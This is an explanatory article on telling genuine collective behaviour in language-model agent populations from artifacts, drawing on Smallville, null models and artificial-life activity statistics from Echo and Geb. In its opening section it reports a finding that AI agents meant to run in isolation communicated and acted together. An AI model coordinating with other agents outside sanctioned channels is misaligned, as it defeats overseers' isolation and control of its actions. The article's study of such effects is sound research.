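# Telling real collective behaviour in populations of language-model agents from artifacts

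## What has to be told apart

Language models can run as populations of dozens or thousands of programs, each driven by a model, that exchange messages or share a simulated world. Since 2023 observers have reported that such populations spread news, settle on conventions, divide labour and even found religions. Some of these patterns result from interaction among the agents, while others are artifacts, which look collective but have another cause, such as an instruction, a habit of the underlying model, or chance. The difference matters for safety because tests of single agents can miss behaviour that arises only when agents interact. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI agents that should have been running in isolation had communicated and acted together.

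The best-known early case is gentler. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a simulated town, Smallville, with 25 characters and ran it for two days of game time. By the end, thirteen of them knew about a Valentine's Day party at the local café, and five turned up on time. One guest, Maria, had brought Klaus, her secret crush.

Nobody scripted the invitations, but the experimenters had given one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a party at the café from 5 to 7 p.m. on February 14th. They had also written Maria's crush into her description. Park and colleagues mention only one seed in their abstract, the party, but they list the crush as well later in the paper. A third seed was a plan for an agent named Sam to run for mayor.

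After the seeding, the number of agents who knew of Sam's candidacy rose from one to eight. Twelve agents heard about the party from others. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments and four said they were interested but made no plan to go. The share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to about 222. To measure the spread of news, Park and colleagues interviewed every agent at the end. For each "yes", they searched that agent's stored memories for the conversation in which it had heard the news, and they found one every time.

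That is a strong check for the spread of news, since a language model could easily guess that a small town has an election. The other results had little to be compared with. Park and colleagues switched off parts of the agents' memory and asked 100 people to rank how believable the resulting interview answers were, but this tested agents individually, using memories from the same full run. They report no run without the party seed, no run in which the agents could not talk, and no repeat of the original two-day run, which had cost thousands of dollars.

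### How the agents work

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a description of its situation, called the prompt, and chooses the next action or message. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues define such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code around it. The harness writes the prompt, reads the model's answer, calls any tools (such as a web browser), stores information needed later, and repeats the cycle without waiting for a person.

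One turn in Smallville went roughly as follows. The harness described whatever was within an agent's visual range in plain sentences and added them to a file of memories. The file was too long for the model to read whole, so the harness scored each memory by how recently the agent had used it, how important the model had rated it on a scale of 1 to 10, and how closely it matched the present situation. The harness put the highest-scoring memories into the prompt with a summary of the character. The model, a version of ChatGPT, returned a sentence describing an action, and the code turned that sentence into movement. From time to time the harness also prompted the model for plans and for general conclusions about recent events, and stored those as memories too. When two agents talked, the harness prompted them alternately, giving each the dialogue so far.

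Populations have since grown much larger. Van Duijn and colleagues describe AgentSociety, a simulated city of more than 10,000 agents, and OASIS, a social-media simulator that supports up to a million. In OASIS, not every action involves a call to the model and not all agents are always active, so some of the population's behaviour comes from ordinary code.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, give a compact description that fits all of these systems. Each agent *i* has an internal state *h*. In every round it takes in an observation *e* of its environment and social information *d* from the other agents, and updates:

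$$h_i^{(t+1)} = f_i\big(e_i^{(t+1)},\, d_i^{(t+1)}\big), \qquad \big(d_1^{(t+1)},\dots,d_n^{(t+1)}\big) = \phi_t\big(h_1^{(t)},\dots,h_n^{(t)}\big)$$

The exchange function φ turns the agents' current states into what each agent receives next. If a pattern persists when the experimenter cuts φ, it did not need interaction. *f* is harder to deal with, because a language model already has social habits when the experiment begins. In older work on learning agents, as Ferrarotti and colleagues point out, each agent started as a blank slate, so any social habit it showed had to come from the experiment.

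### Where a pattern can come from

Smallville supplies examples of most of the rival explanations.

| Source | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human authorship | A person writes or orders the behaviour | A user poses as the "inner voice" of an agent called John and tells him to run against Sam; John runs |
| Prompt and software design | The instructions or the code steer the outcome | Agents walk into shops after closing time, probably because no text told them the hours |
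| Model prior | What a model tends to say or choose because of its training, before it meets any other agent | Conversation all over town is formal and polite |
| Data leakage | The training data contain the experiment, or its known result | A model that has read about a famous experiment reproduces the published finding |
| Common cause | A shared model, prompt or signal makes agents behave alike without influencing one another | Several agents enter an occupied one-person bathroom in a dormitory, each assuming that dormitory bathrooms hold several people |
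| Chance | Another run would come out differently | Most of a group happen to pick the same name at random |
| Collective dynamics | Change depends on which agents interact, when, and what passes between them | Seven agents learn of Sam's candidacy |

These sources can overlap. A model prior belongs to one agent, but it becomes a common cause when the whole population runs on the same model. This uniformity also limits what a simulation can discover. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that when a social pattern depends on differences between people, conclusions drawn from a population with too little variety may not apply outside it. Data leakage is harder to rule out than an ordinary prior, because the answer the model may have seen in training is the same result the experimenter hopes to see emerge. Critics have raised this objection to experiments on naming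 conventions.

A single agent's behaviour can come from both its model's training and its conversations with other agents. Other characters kept proposing things for Isabella's party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely refused, although the ideas did not fit her character. Eventually she said that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that training the model to follow instructions makes agents too cooperative. That would explain why she agreed, but not why she took up literature in particular, which depended on who had spoken to her.

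### Three claims that travel together

*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) cites Smallville and later simulations as establishing that collective behaviours in these populations are "genuine emergent phenomena, not mere aggregations of individual responses". "Genuine" can cover at least three claims, and each needs separate evidence: that interaction caused the pattern, that the pattern is new relative to the training data, and that new patterns will keep appearing without limit.

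In the party example, interaction produced the guest list, in the sense that different encounters would probably have brought different guests. The idea of the party was not new, since the internet is full of Valentine's parties. Both the prompt and the agents' interaction are needed to explain the gathering, because without the plan seeded in Isabella's prompt there would presumably have been no party, and without conversation there would have been no guests.

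Behaviour can also be new without being caused by interaction, since a single model working alone can write a sentence that nobody has written before. Cases are hard to judge when interaction is a plausible cause but the behaviour may not be new. Project Sid, a 2024 experiment, placed up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, where observers reported farmers, miners and guards, rules about taxation, and religious ideas passing between settlements. Van Duijn and colleagues call the result striking but caution that the training data probably contain many descriptions of all these roles and behaviours. They consider emergence hard to tell from retrieval, because agents that converge on a norm may have created it together or simply recalled it.

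Continuing novelty, which researchers call open-endedness, requires still more evidence. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, propose a mechanism for it in which agents write tools and leave them in a common store, where other agents inherit and recombine them, so that the population expands its own range of possible actions. An observer can watch this happen, but a population that invents a hundred tools in one week may have nothing left to invent in the next, so the only way to find out whether the novelty continues is to keep counting new tools.

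### Two meanings of emergence

In its loose sense, emergence is global order that arises from local interaction, as when a flock holds together although each bird attends only to its neighbours. People usually mean this when they call the behaviour of an agent population emergent.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines emergence more strictly. Suppose a system consists of many small parts, and a rule determines how the state of each part changes. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions (the starting state and any accidents or inputs along the way), but only by simulating the system step by step.

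Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. The only rule is that a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris in all directions and settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps. People learned this by running it, and nobody knows a way to tell in advance whether the pattern will grow for ever. Bedau attributes the need to run it to the system rather than to human slowness, since even a calculator of unlimited power would have to go through the steps. Some philosophers still object that a definition based on what can be derived concerns only knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes this objection to Wilson (2013) and tries to answer it.

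In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau later contrasted weak emergence with "resultant" properties, which can be derived from the parts without simulation. For example, if every point of a figure lies at the same distance from a centre, the figure is a circle. Smallville probably had properties of both kinds. The town's politeness looks resultant, or close to it, because a few questions put to one isolated agent would reveal it. The guest list looks weakly emergent because it depended on many chance meetings. Yet calling it weakly emergent excludes almost nothing in the table above, because complicated software with a party written into its prompt can also be impossible to predict without running it.

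Researchers disagree about how far the inner workings of such a system can be inspected. Najarro and colleagues argue that because the agents use ordinary language, an investigator can read their messages and ask them questions. *Too Human to Model* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that lifelike agents blur the causal link between what individuals do and what the group does. In Smallville, reading the agents' memories established how the news travelled. Asking them was less reliable. For example, an agent named Rajiv had heard of Sam's candidacy, but in an interview he said only that he had not been following the election closely.

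### Null models

A null model is a version of the system, or of its data, that lacks the process in question. The researcher uses it to see what still appears without that process.

Suppose that 25 agents each choose one of two names for a new park, and 18 choose the same one. If each agent had tossed a fair coin instead, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4.3 percent of the time, so chance is a poor explanation but not an absurd one. Chance becomes a much better explanation if the observer looked at twenty unrelated questions and reported the most striking result, because at least one of twenty sets of coin tosses would be that lopsided about 59 percent of the time.

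Now suppose that the model, when asked alone, picks the first name 70 percent of the time. The right comparison is then a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, which gives 18 or more heads with a probability of about 51 percent, without any agent influencing another. A fair coin leaves out both the interaction and the model's prior, so a result that is unlikely under a fair coin could be due to either.

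The same problem arises with real agents, where the experimenter has to decide what a population "without interaction" can still do. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) made populations of eight copies of one model, identical except for a private brief about how to divide a public budget. Some populations talked in pairs for 30 rounds, while others received the same briefs but did not talk. Each agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, at the start and at the end, and Zheng and colleagues added up the changes across five traits. The populations that talked changed more in each of two budget scenarios, by 0.917 points (p = 0.0008) and 0.912 points (p = 0.0039), or about 0.18 of a point per trait.

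Zheng and colleagues then tried a stricter control, in which agents with the same briefs made the same number of model calls but wrote only to themselves. These solitary agents exceeded the silent ones by 0.688 and 0.713 points, roughly three quarters of the original effect. Talking agents exceeded solitary ones by 0.230 and 0.200 points, but both confidence intervals include zero, and each scenario had only eight talking runs and five solitary ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that social interaction changed the agents. A more cautious reading is that thirty rounds of generating text changed them, and that interaction may have added to the effect. The paper's practical advice to count each interacting population as one observation, however many agents it contains, holds either way, because agents that have talked share a history.

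Artificial life researchers ran controls of this kind long before language models. In a simulation that Bedau describes, simple agents search for resources and pass their genes to offspring, and one of the genes sets the agent's own mutation rate. When Bedau and colleagues let that gene drift at random, the population's mutation rates varied with no clear trend. When natural selection could act on it, the rates fell steeply and clustered between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Mutation occurred in both cases, so mutation alone could not account for the fall. A neutral shadow extends the idea to a whole population. It is a parallel run that copies the timing of births and deaths from the real one but picks at random who reproduces and who dies.

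## Echo: counting adaptive novelty against a run without selection

John Holland designed Echo, a simulated world of competing creatures, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann asked him for a model of how natural selection creates complex structures. New genotypes (complete sets of inherited traits) keep appearing in Echo, and some of them spread and last. But mutation and luck would produce new genotypes, including a few long-lived ones, even if none were better than any other. To find out how much of Echo's novelty lasted because it was useful, researchers compared Echo with a "neutral shadow", a run without selection.

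Echo's creatures are much simpler than language-model agents. Each has a genome written in a handful of letters, which are also the world's resources, so a creature can copy itself only after collecting enough of each letter to spell its genome again. It gets letters from its surroundings, by trading, or by killing another creature, and it loses some to a metabolic tax. Whether two creatures fight, trade or mate depends on whether certain stretches of their genomes match. Nobody scores the creatures from outside, so a genome does well only if its bearers survive and reproduce among the neighbours they happen to have.

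### Counting persistence

*Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) introduced the counting method in a simulation of bugs searching for food. Each bug had a table of 1,024 genes, and each gene set the bug's move for one thing it might sense. A counter on each gene rose by one whenever the bug used that gene. Offspring inherited the counts, except that a mutated gene's count went back to zero. Since moving used up food, a gene could build up a high count over many generations only if using it helped the bugs that carried it. Most new genes vanished after a few uses. To separate these from the useful ones, Bedau and Packard looked at a plot of the counts and picked a level (75 uses in one run) that few useless genes passed.

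For Echo, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, used a simpler count and replaced the judgement by eye with a comparison. Their components, the units whose persistence they count, are whole genotypes. A genotype exists as long as at least one living creature has it, and its activity is its age in time steps:

$$a_i(t)=\sum_{k\le t}\Delta_i(k),\qquad \Delta_i(k)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if component } i \text{ exists at time } k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

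Once a genotype has died out its counter reads zero, a convention that Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, spell out. Three statistics follow directly. Diversity *D* is the number of components alive, total cumulative activity is the sum of their counters, and mean cumulative activity is that sum divided by the diversity:

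$$D(t)=\#\{i: a_i(t)>0\},\qquad A_{cum}(t)=\sum_i a_i(t),\qquad \bar A_{cum}(t)=\frac{A_{cum}(t)}{D(t)}$$

A high mean can come from old successes, so a fourth statistic looks for recent ones. New activity counts only components whose age lies in a band from *a₀* to *a₁*, old enough to suggest that they are useful but not much older:

$$A_{new}(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_{i:\,a_0\le a_i(t)\le a_1} a_i(t)$$

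Suppose four genotypes, W to Z, live at various times over five steps, and the band runs from 3 to 4. The column under each name gives that genotype's counter.

| Step | W | X | Y | Z | *D* | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
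| 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 3.67 | 1.33 |

At step 4 both W and Y are in the band, so new activity is (4 + 3)/3, or 2.33. At step 5 W is too old to count as new, so new activity falls to 4/3. The mean jumps at step 3 only because X has died and the same total is now spread over two genotypes instead of three.

All of these numbers can arise without selection. When Echo runs without mutation, a single genotype fills the population and its age increases by one at every step, so mean activity grows forever even though nothing is adapting.

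### Building the shadow

The shadow shows how much activity to expect from turnover and luck. Bedau and colleagues build it as follows.

1. They take the time of every birth and every death from an Echo run, along with its mutation rate.
2. They set up a population of nominal creatures. A shadow creature has a genotype label and dates of birth, reproduction and death, and nothing else. It has no location, collects no letters and never meets another creature.
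3. Whenever a creature is born in Echo, they pick a parent from the shadow population at random, each member having the same chance. The child inherits the parent's label unless a mutation gives it a new one.
4. Whenever a creature dies in Echo, they pick a shadow creature at random and remove it.
5. They keep activity counters for the shadow genotypes, exactly as for the real ones.

Events in Echo affect the shadow population, but never the reverse. A shadow genotype can last a long time or become very common, but only by luck, because its label has no effect on what happens to its bearers. Adaptation in Echo can still affect the shadow population indirectly. If a useful genotype sets off a population boom in Echo, the shadow population booms too, though the extra births go to random parents. The shadow population also has its own history, so it can diverge further from the real one the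 longer a run lasts.

Bedau and colleagues then subtract the shadow's activity from Echo's. If the shadow in the small example ends with four genotypes aged 3, 1, 1 and 1, its mean activity is 1.5. Subtracting this from Echo's 3.67 leaves 2.17 as evidence of adaptation. If the difference is negligible or negative, they treat the adaptive activity as zero.

### Setting the threshold

The shadow also determines where to place the band for new activity. For one run of five million steps and its shadow, Bedau and colleagues separately pooled the activity counts from all time steps and plotted how often each value occurred. Low values were more common in the shadow, and high values in Echo, where selection can preserve a good genotype. The two curves crossed at an activity of 2.1 × 10⁵, where a count was equally likely to have come from either population.

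They placed the edges of the band on either side of this crossing point, *a′*, at a distance that depends on the highest activity in either run:

$$a_0,\,a_1 = a' \mp 0.05\,(a_{max}-a')$$

This gave a band from 1.7 × 10⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁵, which implies that the longest-lived genotype lasted for about a million steps. The 5 percent threshold is a convention. In the lower part of the band, the shadow's counts are still more common than those from the run with selection, so entering the band does not show that a genotype is adaptive. This is one reason the subtraction matters for new activity as well as for the mean.

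### Other ways to remove selection

A run "without selection" can mean several different things. *The Ecology of Echo* (Hraber, Jones and Forrest, 1997) had earlier compared Echo with a version in which biased coin tosses decided whether two creatures fought, traded or mated. The creatures still gathered letters, were taxed and copied themselves, so a genome that suited the available letters could presumably still outcompete others. In both versions, larger worlds held more genotypes. After 10,000 steps, the number of genotypes increased with area roughly to the power 0.93 in Echo and 0.70 in the coin-toss version (the usual figure for natural ecosystems is about 0.25). This comparison isolates the effect of the matching rules, which is narrower than the effect of selection as a whole.

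Ecolab, a model of an evolving ecology, needed a different shadow design because its equations track the number of individuals in each species, not each individual's fate. In Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, the shadow gets the same population changes as the real ecology, but shuffled among the species. If three species change by +5, −2 and 0, their shadow counterparts might change by 0, +5 and −2. In the long run, each shadow species therefore behaves like an average one. Whenever a species' real population exceeds its shadow population, its activity increases by the difference.

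Other Ecolab studies had used an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals. Standish compared the two activity distributions and found that they were nearly equal between 10 and 50, and that only activity above 50 was very likely to come from adaptation. With the old threshold, Standish would have attributed activity between 10 and 50 to adaptation, even though chance produces it about as often.

Making a new shadow for every system is laborious, and it is hard to compare systems that each have their own. Rechtsteiner and Bedau, in *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, tried a single generic model instead, with a fixed population size and a fixed rate of reproduction. They tested it on a version of the simulated bugs. Its results were nearly the same as those of a tailored shadow, except early in the run, when the real population was still fluctuating.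 They also expressed the result as a ratio:

$$\bar A_{excess}=\frac{\bar A_{observed}-\bar A_{neutral}}{\bar A_{neutral}}$$

Activity ten times the neutral level thus gives an excess of 9. Rechtsteiner and Bedau warn against reading the excess as a measure of how well adapted the components are. If a set of useful genotypes persists, its activity keeps rising even though evolution has stopped producing anything new.

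### Three classes of dynamics

After subtracting the shadow's activity, Bedau and colleagues sort long-term behaviour into three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Some Echo runs, all shadows |
| 2: bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Other Echo runs |
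| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Fossil record |

In class 3, total activity grows without limit because it is diversity multiplied by mean activity, and diversity keeps growing while mean activity levels off.

The definitions are stricter than the words suggest. A quantity *f* is unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, tends to a number above zero. It is positive if its average over time does the same:

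$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\sup f(t)}{t}>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\int_0^t f(t)\,dt}{t}>0$$

Diversity that grew forever in proportion to the square root of time would therefore count as bounded. Both limits are also defined over infinite time, but every simulation ends, so assigning a system to class 3 always involves extrapolation.

Other combinations are possible. Standish reports that Bedau later added a class with bounded diversity, no new activity and ever-growing mean activity, which moved the biosphere from class 3 to class 4. Ecolab behaves this way when mutation is too rare: the ecology sheds its unviable species, settles down, and the survivors go on accumulating activity. (Standish's abstract assigns this class to high mutation instead, contradicting the body of the paper.)

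To classify Echo, Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate and the probability of interaction from 0 to 1, and the metabolic tax from 0 to 0.45. Echo fell in class 1 when the mutation rate was close to 0 or close to 1. With almost no mutation, Echo and its shadow each consist of one ageing genotype, so the subtraction leaves nothing. With a rate close to 1, nearly every child has a unique genotype, which disappears before its merits can make any difference.

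Between these extremes, the other settings mattered. In two runs with the same mutation rate, 0.01, Echo did no better than its shadow when interaction and tax were very low (0.05 and 0.01), but clearly exceeded it when they were higher (0.85 and 0.15). Mutation alone therefore cannot explain the excess. Class 2 behaviour appeared with mutation rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹, interaction from 0.5 to 1 and tax from 0.15 to 0.4. Echo never reached class 3, because its diversity always stayed bounded. The shadows all fell in class 1 only because subtracting one shadow from another leaves nothing, so this result adds no evidence for the classes.

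The excess in class 2 is good evidence of selection, but it doesn't show what selection produced. Smith and Bedau (2000), in *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?*, examined the successful genomes one by one. In run after run the creatures came to trade a single letter, and each genome that took over contained more copies of that letter than the one before. In one run the number of *d*s rose from three to seven over 100,000 steps, but none of the mutations that added them gave the creatures a new way to interact or made them better at gathering letters. The extra copies made it harder to reproduce, so the creatures lived longer and their population was larger. Smith and Bedau could not fully explain how such a genome begins to spread among rivals that reproduce faster.

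Holland had hoped for something like the relationship in which ants protect caterpillars from parasitic flies and collect honeydew in return. Smith and Bedau instead found "genotypic diversity without phenotypic diversity", meaning many different genomes that did much the same thing.

### The fossil record without a shadow

For the history of life, Bedau and colleagues used two fossil catalogues. Benton's covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms, and Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. A family is a group of related species, and fossil data are much more complete for families than for species. Each family counts as a component from its first appearance to its last, and its age is measured in millions of years.

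Both catalogues, followed from the Cambrian explosion onwards, fall in class 3. Mass extinctions show up as sharp drops, but diversity rises over the whole period and durable new families keep appearing. Mean activity rises until the Permian, which ended about 250 million years ago, and shows no trend after that.

Bedau and colleagues did not use a shadow for the fossil data. They argue that a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving a trace, so any family in the record has already shown its adaptive value. They therefore set the band for new activity at the very bottom of the age scale. The argument has some merit, and a shadow like Echo's was impossible anyway because nobody knows when individual fossil organisms were born and died.

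Still, the argument deals only with families that were worse than their rivals. A shadow is meant to account for components that are no better than their rivals and persist by luck. Such components can persist for a long time; in the Echo run, the crossing point was at 210,000 steps. Coarser null models for fossils also existed. In 1997, Bedau and colleagues had themselves cited Gould, Raup and Sepkoski's comparison, made twenty years earlier, of real and randomly generated branches of the tree of life.

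Diversity is a bigger problem. It alone separates class 3 from class 2, and the subtraction doesn't correct it, even for Echo. It is also a weak sign of adaptation, since Echo's shadow often has more genotypes than Echo. The biosphere's place in class 3 therefore depends on a statistic that no null model had corrected and that factors other than adaptation could have raised.

One possible explanation is a bias that palaeontologists call the "pull of the present", which arises because there are more recent fossils to study than old ones. Another, which Standish points out, is that a single supercontinent broke up into today's continents during this period. If the number of species grows as area to the power 0.3, six equal continents that exchange almost no species should together hold 6 × (1/6)^0.3, or about 3.5, times as many species as one continent of the same total area. That would explain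 a good part of the growth since the Permian.

Standish acknowledges that the estimate is rough, and later added in *Diversity Evolution* that Benton's figures count families while the calculation concerns species. When land organisms are included, there are about five times as many families today as in the Permian. Benton himself doubts the geographical explanation.

The rise could also be temporary. In the 1997 comparison, Bedau and colleagues noticed that total activity in the fossil record looks much like the early part of a run of their simulated bugs, before the bugs run out of ways to improve. They suspect that life keeps getting past such limits because new organisms create niches for others, but the fossil statistics do not test this mechanism.

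So the comparison was uneven. The data do differ, since the number of fossil families grew over hundreds of millions of years and the number of Echo genotypes showed no such long-term growth. But testing whether adaptation caused this difference would have required a random model of how families arise and die out.

A designer can also build growing diversity into a system. In Ecolab, the number of species that can coexist depends on how densely they are linked, for example as predators and prey. Standish changed the mutation rule so that new species tended to have fewer links than their parents, and diversity kept growing in a way that met the criteria for the biosphere's class. The experiment supports specialisation as a possible cause of growing diversity, but the trend towards specialists came from a rule that Standish had written. By then Channon had reported that Geb, another simulated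 world, was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test, and had gone on to look for weaknesses in the test.

### The emergence problem

All of these statistics require someone to decide beforehand what the components are and what counts as their activity. Bedau and colleagues call this the emergence problem. If evolution produced a new kind of component, such as a group of creatures that reproduced as a unit, counters attached to genotypes would not register it directly.

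Bedau and Packard had already described how choosing the wrong thing to count can mislead in both directions. When sexual reproduction brings old genes together in useful new combinations, counters attached to single genes can miss this, since the combinations may spread while each gene stays as common as before. If counters are attached to every stretch of DNA, they show evolution where there is none when stretches with no function change rapidly and the working genes stay the same. Echo provides a mild example of this second error. In one of Smith and Bedau's runs, two genomes that lived side by side for thousands of steps differed only in a tag used for mating, in a population where no creature ever mated. Counting genotypes makes them two components.

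Bedau and colleagues leave open how serious the problem is in practice, but they offer some reassurance. Biologists have already identified the relevant units in the fossil record, and researchers usually understand their simulations well enough to choose sensible units. They also expect a major innovation at one level to disturb the counts at others. For instance, counters attached to cell types would have shown a burst of activity when multicellular life began. Since they saw no such burst in Echo, they conclude that higher-level innovations were probably absent. That inference is fairly weak on its own, because it assumes that any new level would have shown up in the genotypes. The genomes provide better support, because Smith and Bedau read them and found only simple trading populations and short outbreaks of combat.

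Components are harder to choose for culture. Bedau and Packard thought the same bookkeeping could measure the evolution of a whole culture if someone could identify its memes, Richard Dawkins's name for units of cultural transmission. They also proposed treating scientific articles as components and citations as their usage, and remarked that no member of such a population ever dies. So if people keep publishing at a steady rate, diversity, measured as the number of articles with at least one citation, will keep growing whether or not the new articles contain new ideas. The same problem would arise with written objects that language-model agents never delete.

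## Geb: passing the test and finding its faults

In 1998 Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system would reach class 3. Geb reached it three years later, but Channon gave two reasons to distrust the result in *Passing the ALife test*.

Geb is a grid of 20 by 20 squares whose edges wrap round. A square holds at most one agent, so the population cannot exceed 400. Each agent has a small neural network that takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can mate with the agent in front of it, kill that agent, turn left, turn right or move forward. There is no food and no score, so which genes spread depends only on what the agents do to each other.

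The genes are rules for growing the network. Each rule applies to units whose labels begin with certain bits, replaces each one with up to two others, and specifies how to link them. Every run starts with agents whose genome is a single bit, too short to hold any rule. In each run, the first species to dominate spun in circles while trying to mate and kill at the same time. Signals from neighbours doing the same kept these agents going. "Rebels" then appeared that could turn to face a spinner and attack it. Channon (2006) admits in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* that the agents after that became too complicated to analyse, and that only statistics could show whether evolution was still going on.

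Channon used parts of the growth rules as components rather than whole genotypes, because much of a long Geb genome does nothing. Each component was the label that a rule looks for together with its linking instructions, counted only if an agent would use the rule. Geb caps both the population and the size of each network, so the number of these components cannot grow forever. Channon therefore divided class 3 into systems with unlimited growth in diversity (3a), in mean activity (3b), or in both (3c), and Geb could pass only through 3b.

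Channon ran Geb twenty times, each time with a neutral shadow. A typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. Recording every step would have taken too long, so every thousand steps the program took a snapshot of the components in use.

Bedau's method for placing the new-activity band gave a crossing point of about 142,000, but many components in the shadow had reached that level by the end of the run. Channon moved the band up to between 280,000 and 320,000, which made the test harder to pass. In the last million steps, less than 3.5 percent of the shadow's activity lay above 280,000, while about 27 percent of the real run's activity lay above 320,000. The real run's new activity stayed positive and the gap between its mean activity and the shadow's kept growing, so the result was class 3b.

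Three of the twenty runs went differently. Two populations nearly died out, although Channon had set a floor of twenty agents. In the third, a mutation left the only surviving species spinning and attacking but never reproducing. A few agents introduced from any of the other runs quickly replaced that species. Channon attributes these failures to a world too small for more than one or two species. That is plausible, but "unbounded" then describes the typical run, not Geb itself.

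### Two faults in the test

Channon's main worry was that after millions of steps the shadow has drifted far from the real population. In the real run, the components in use probably resemble one another closely, so a mutation in one successful component is fairly likely to produce another successful one. The same mutation in the shadow is more likely to produce something useless. The comparison therefore no longer isolates selection, because the effects of mutation also differ between the two populations.

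The other fault is that the test uses mean activity, which a single long-lived component can keep raising. Suppose a system always has ten components, one of which has been there from the start, and the other nine are always replaced within 100 steps. After a million steps the mean activity is at least 100,000 and still rising, but the median never exceeds 100. Channon concluded that a system should count as class 3b only if its median activity is unbounded.

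By that standard the first test was inconclusive. Median activity rose in both Geb and its shadow. In 2001 Channon thought the difference between them looked bounded, but in 2006 he thought it allowed no firm conclusion. Neither reading was very reliable, because the shadow had drifted for six million steps.

### Resetting the shadow

Channon fixed this by resetting the shadow to match the real population after each snapshot. The program copies the real population and its whole activity history into the shadow, then runs the shadow for a thousand steps, choosing at random which individuals reproduce and which die. At the next snapshot, Channon checks which components are still in use in each population.

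This rules out the old way of subtracting one average from another. Because every reset copies the real history, the shadow's total, mean and median now grow without limit whenever the real ones do. The shadow's mean even rises between resets, since components with low counts tend to disappear first. Channon therefore subtracts component by component. With *R* for the real run, *S* for the shadow and *N* for the normalised value:

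$$\Delta_i^N(t)=\Delta_i^R(t)-\Delta_i^S(t),\qquad a_i^N(t)=\begin{cases}\sum_{\tau\le t}\Delta_i^N(\tau) & \text{if } i \text{ exists in the real run at } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each Δ on the right is 1 if the component is present in that population and 0 otherwise. Here is one component over three snapshots, counting one unit per snapshot.

| Snapshot | In the real run? | In the shadow? | Change | Normalised activity | Ordinary activity |
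|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | No | +1 | 2 | 3 |

At the second snapshot the component had also survived random selection, so its presence in the real run isn't evidence that it was useful. If it had instead disappeared from the real run by the third snapshot but survived in the shadow, the change would have been −1 and the running sum would have dropped to 0.

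The statistics for the whole system follow as before, using only components present in the real run:

$$A_{cum}^N(t)=\sum_i a_i^N(t),\qquad \tilde A_{cum}^N(t)=\operatorname{median}_i\, a_i^N(t),\qquad A_{new}^N(t)=\frac{1}{D^R(t)}\sum_{i\ \text{new at } t} a_i^N(t)$$

Channon also had to replace the new-activity band. A component that makes no difference to its bearers is as likely to outlast its copy in the shadow as to be outlasted by it, so its normalised activity fluctuates around zero. The most negative value in a run therefore indicates how far chance can move normalised activity from zero, and Channon uses the same distance above zero as the threshold. A component counts as new only once, at the snapshot where it reaches the threshold. In a second set of twenty runs, the lowest value was always above −30, so Channon set the threshold at 30.

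The shadow has to be reset often enough to stop it drifting again, but if resets are too frequent, random selection has no time to remove anything and the two populations look the same. A thousand steps between resets seems to have been long enough, since even the most active components often disappeared from the shadow within that time.

Geb passed again. In the typical run the normalised total, mean and median all kept growing, and new activity stayed positive. This time three of the twenty populations effectively died out, and two stagnated when their only species stopped reproducing. Channon also argued that ever-longer genomes could not produce this result without selection. If selection in the real run were random too, each component's normalised activity would be a random walk with steps equally likely to go up or down. Such a walk can move far from zero, but its record height grows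 more slowly than time, so it would not meet Bedau's definition of unbounded.

### Trying to fool the test

A good way to check a test is to build something that should fail it and see whether it passes. Maley (1999), in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, tried this before Geb, with toy models on a grid of 256 by 256 squares. In the simplest model, each species spread into empty neighbouring squares, and each new species differed from its parent by one bit. No species had any advantage, but diversity needed only empty space to grow, and it climbed steadily until Maley stopped the model with half the grid full.

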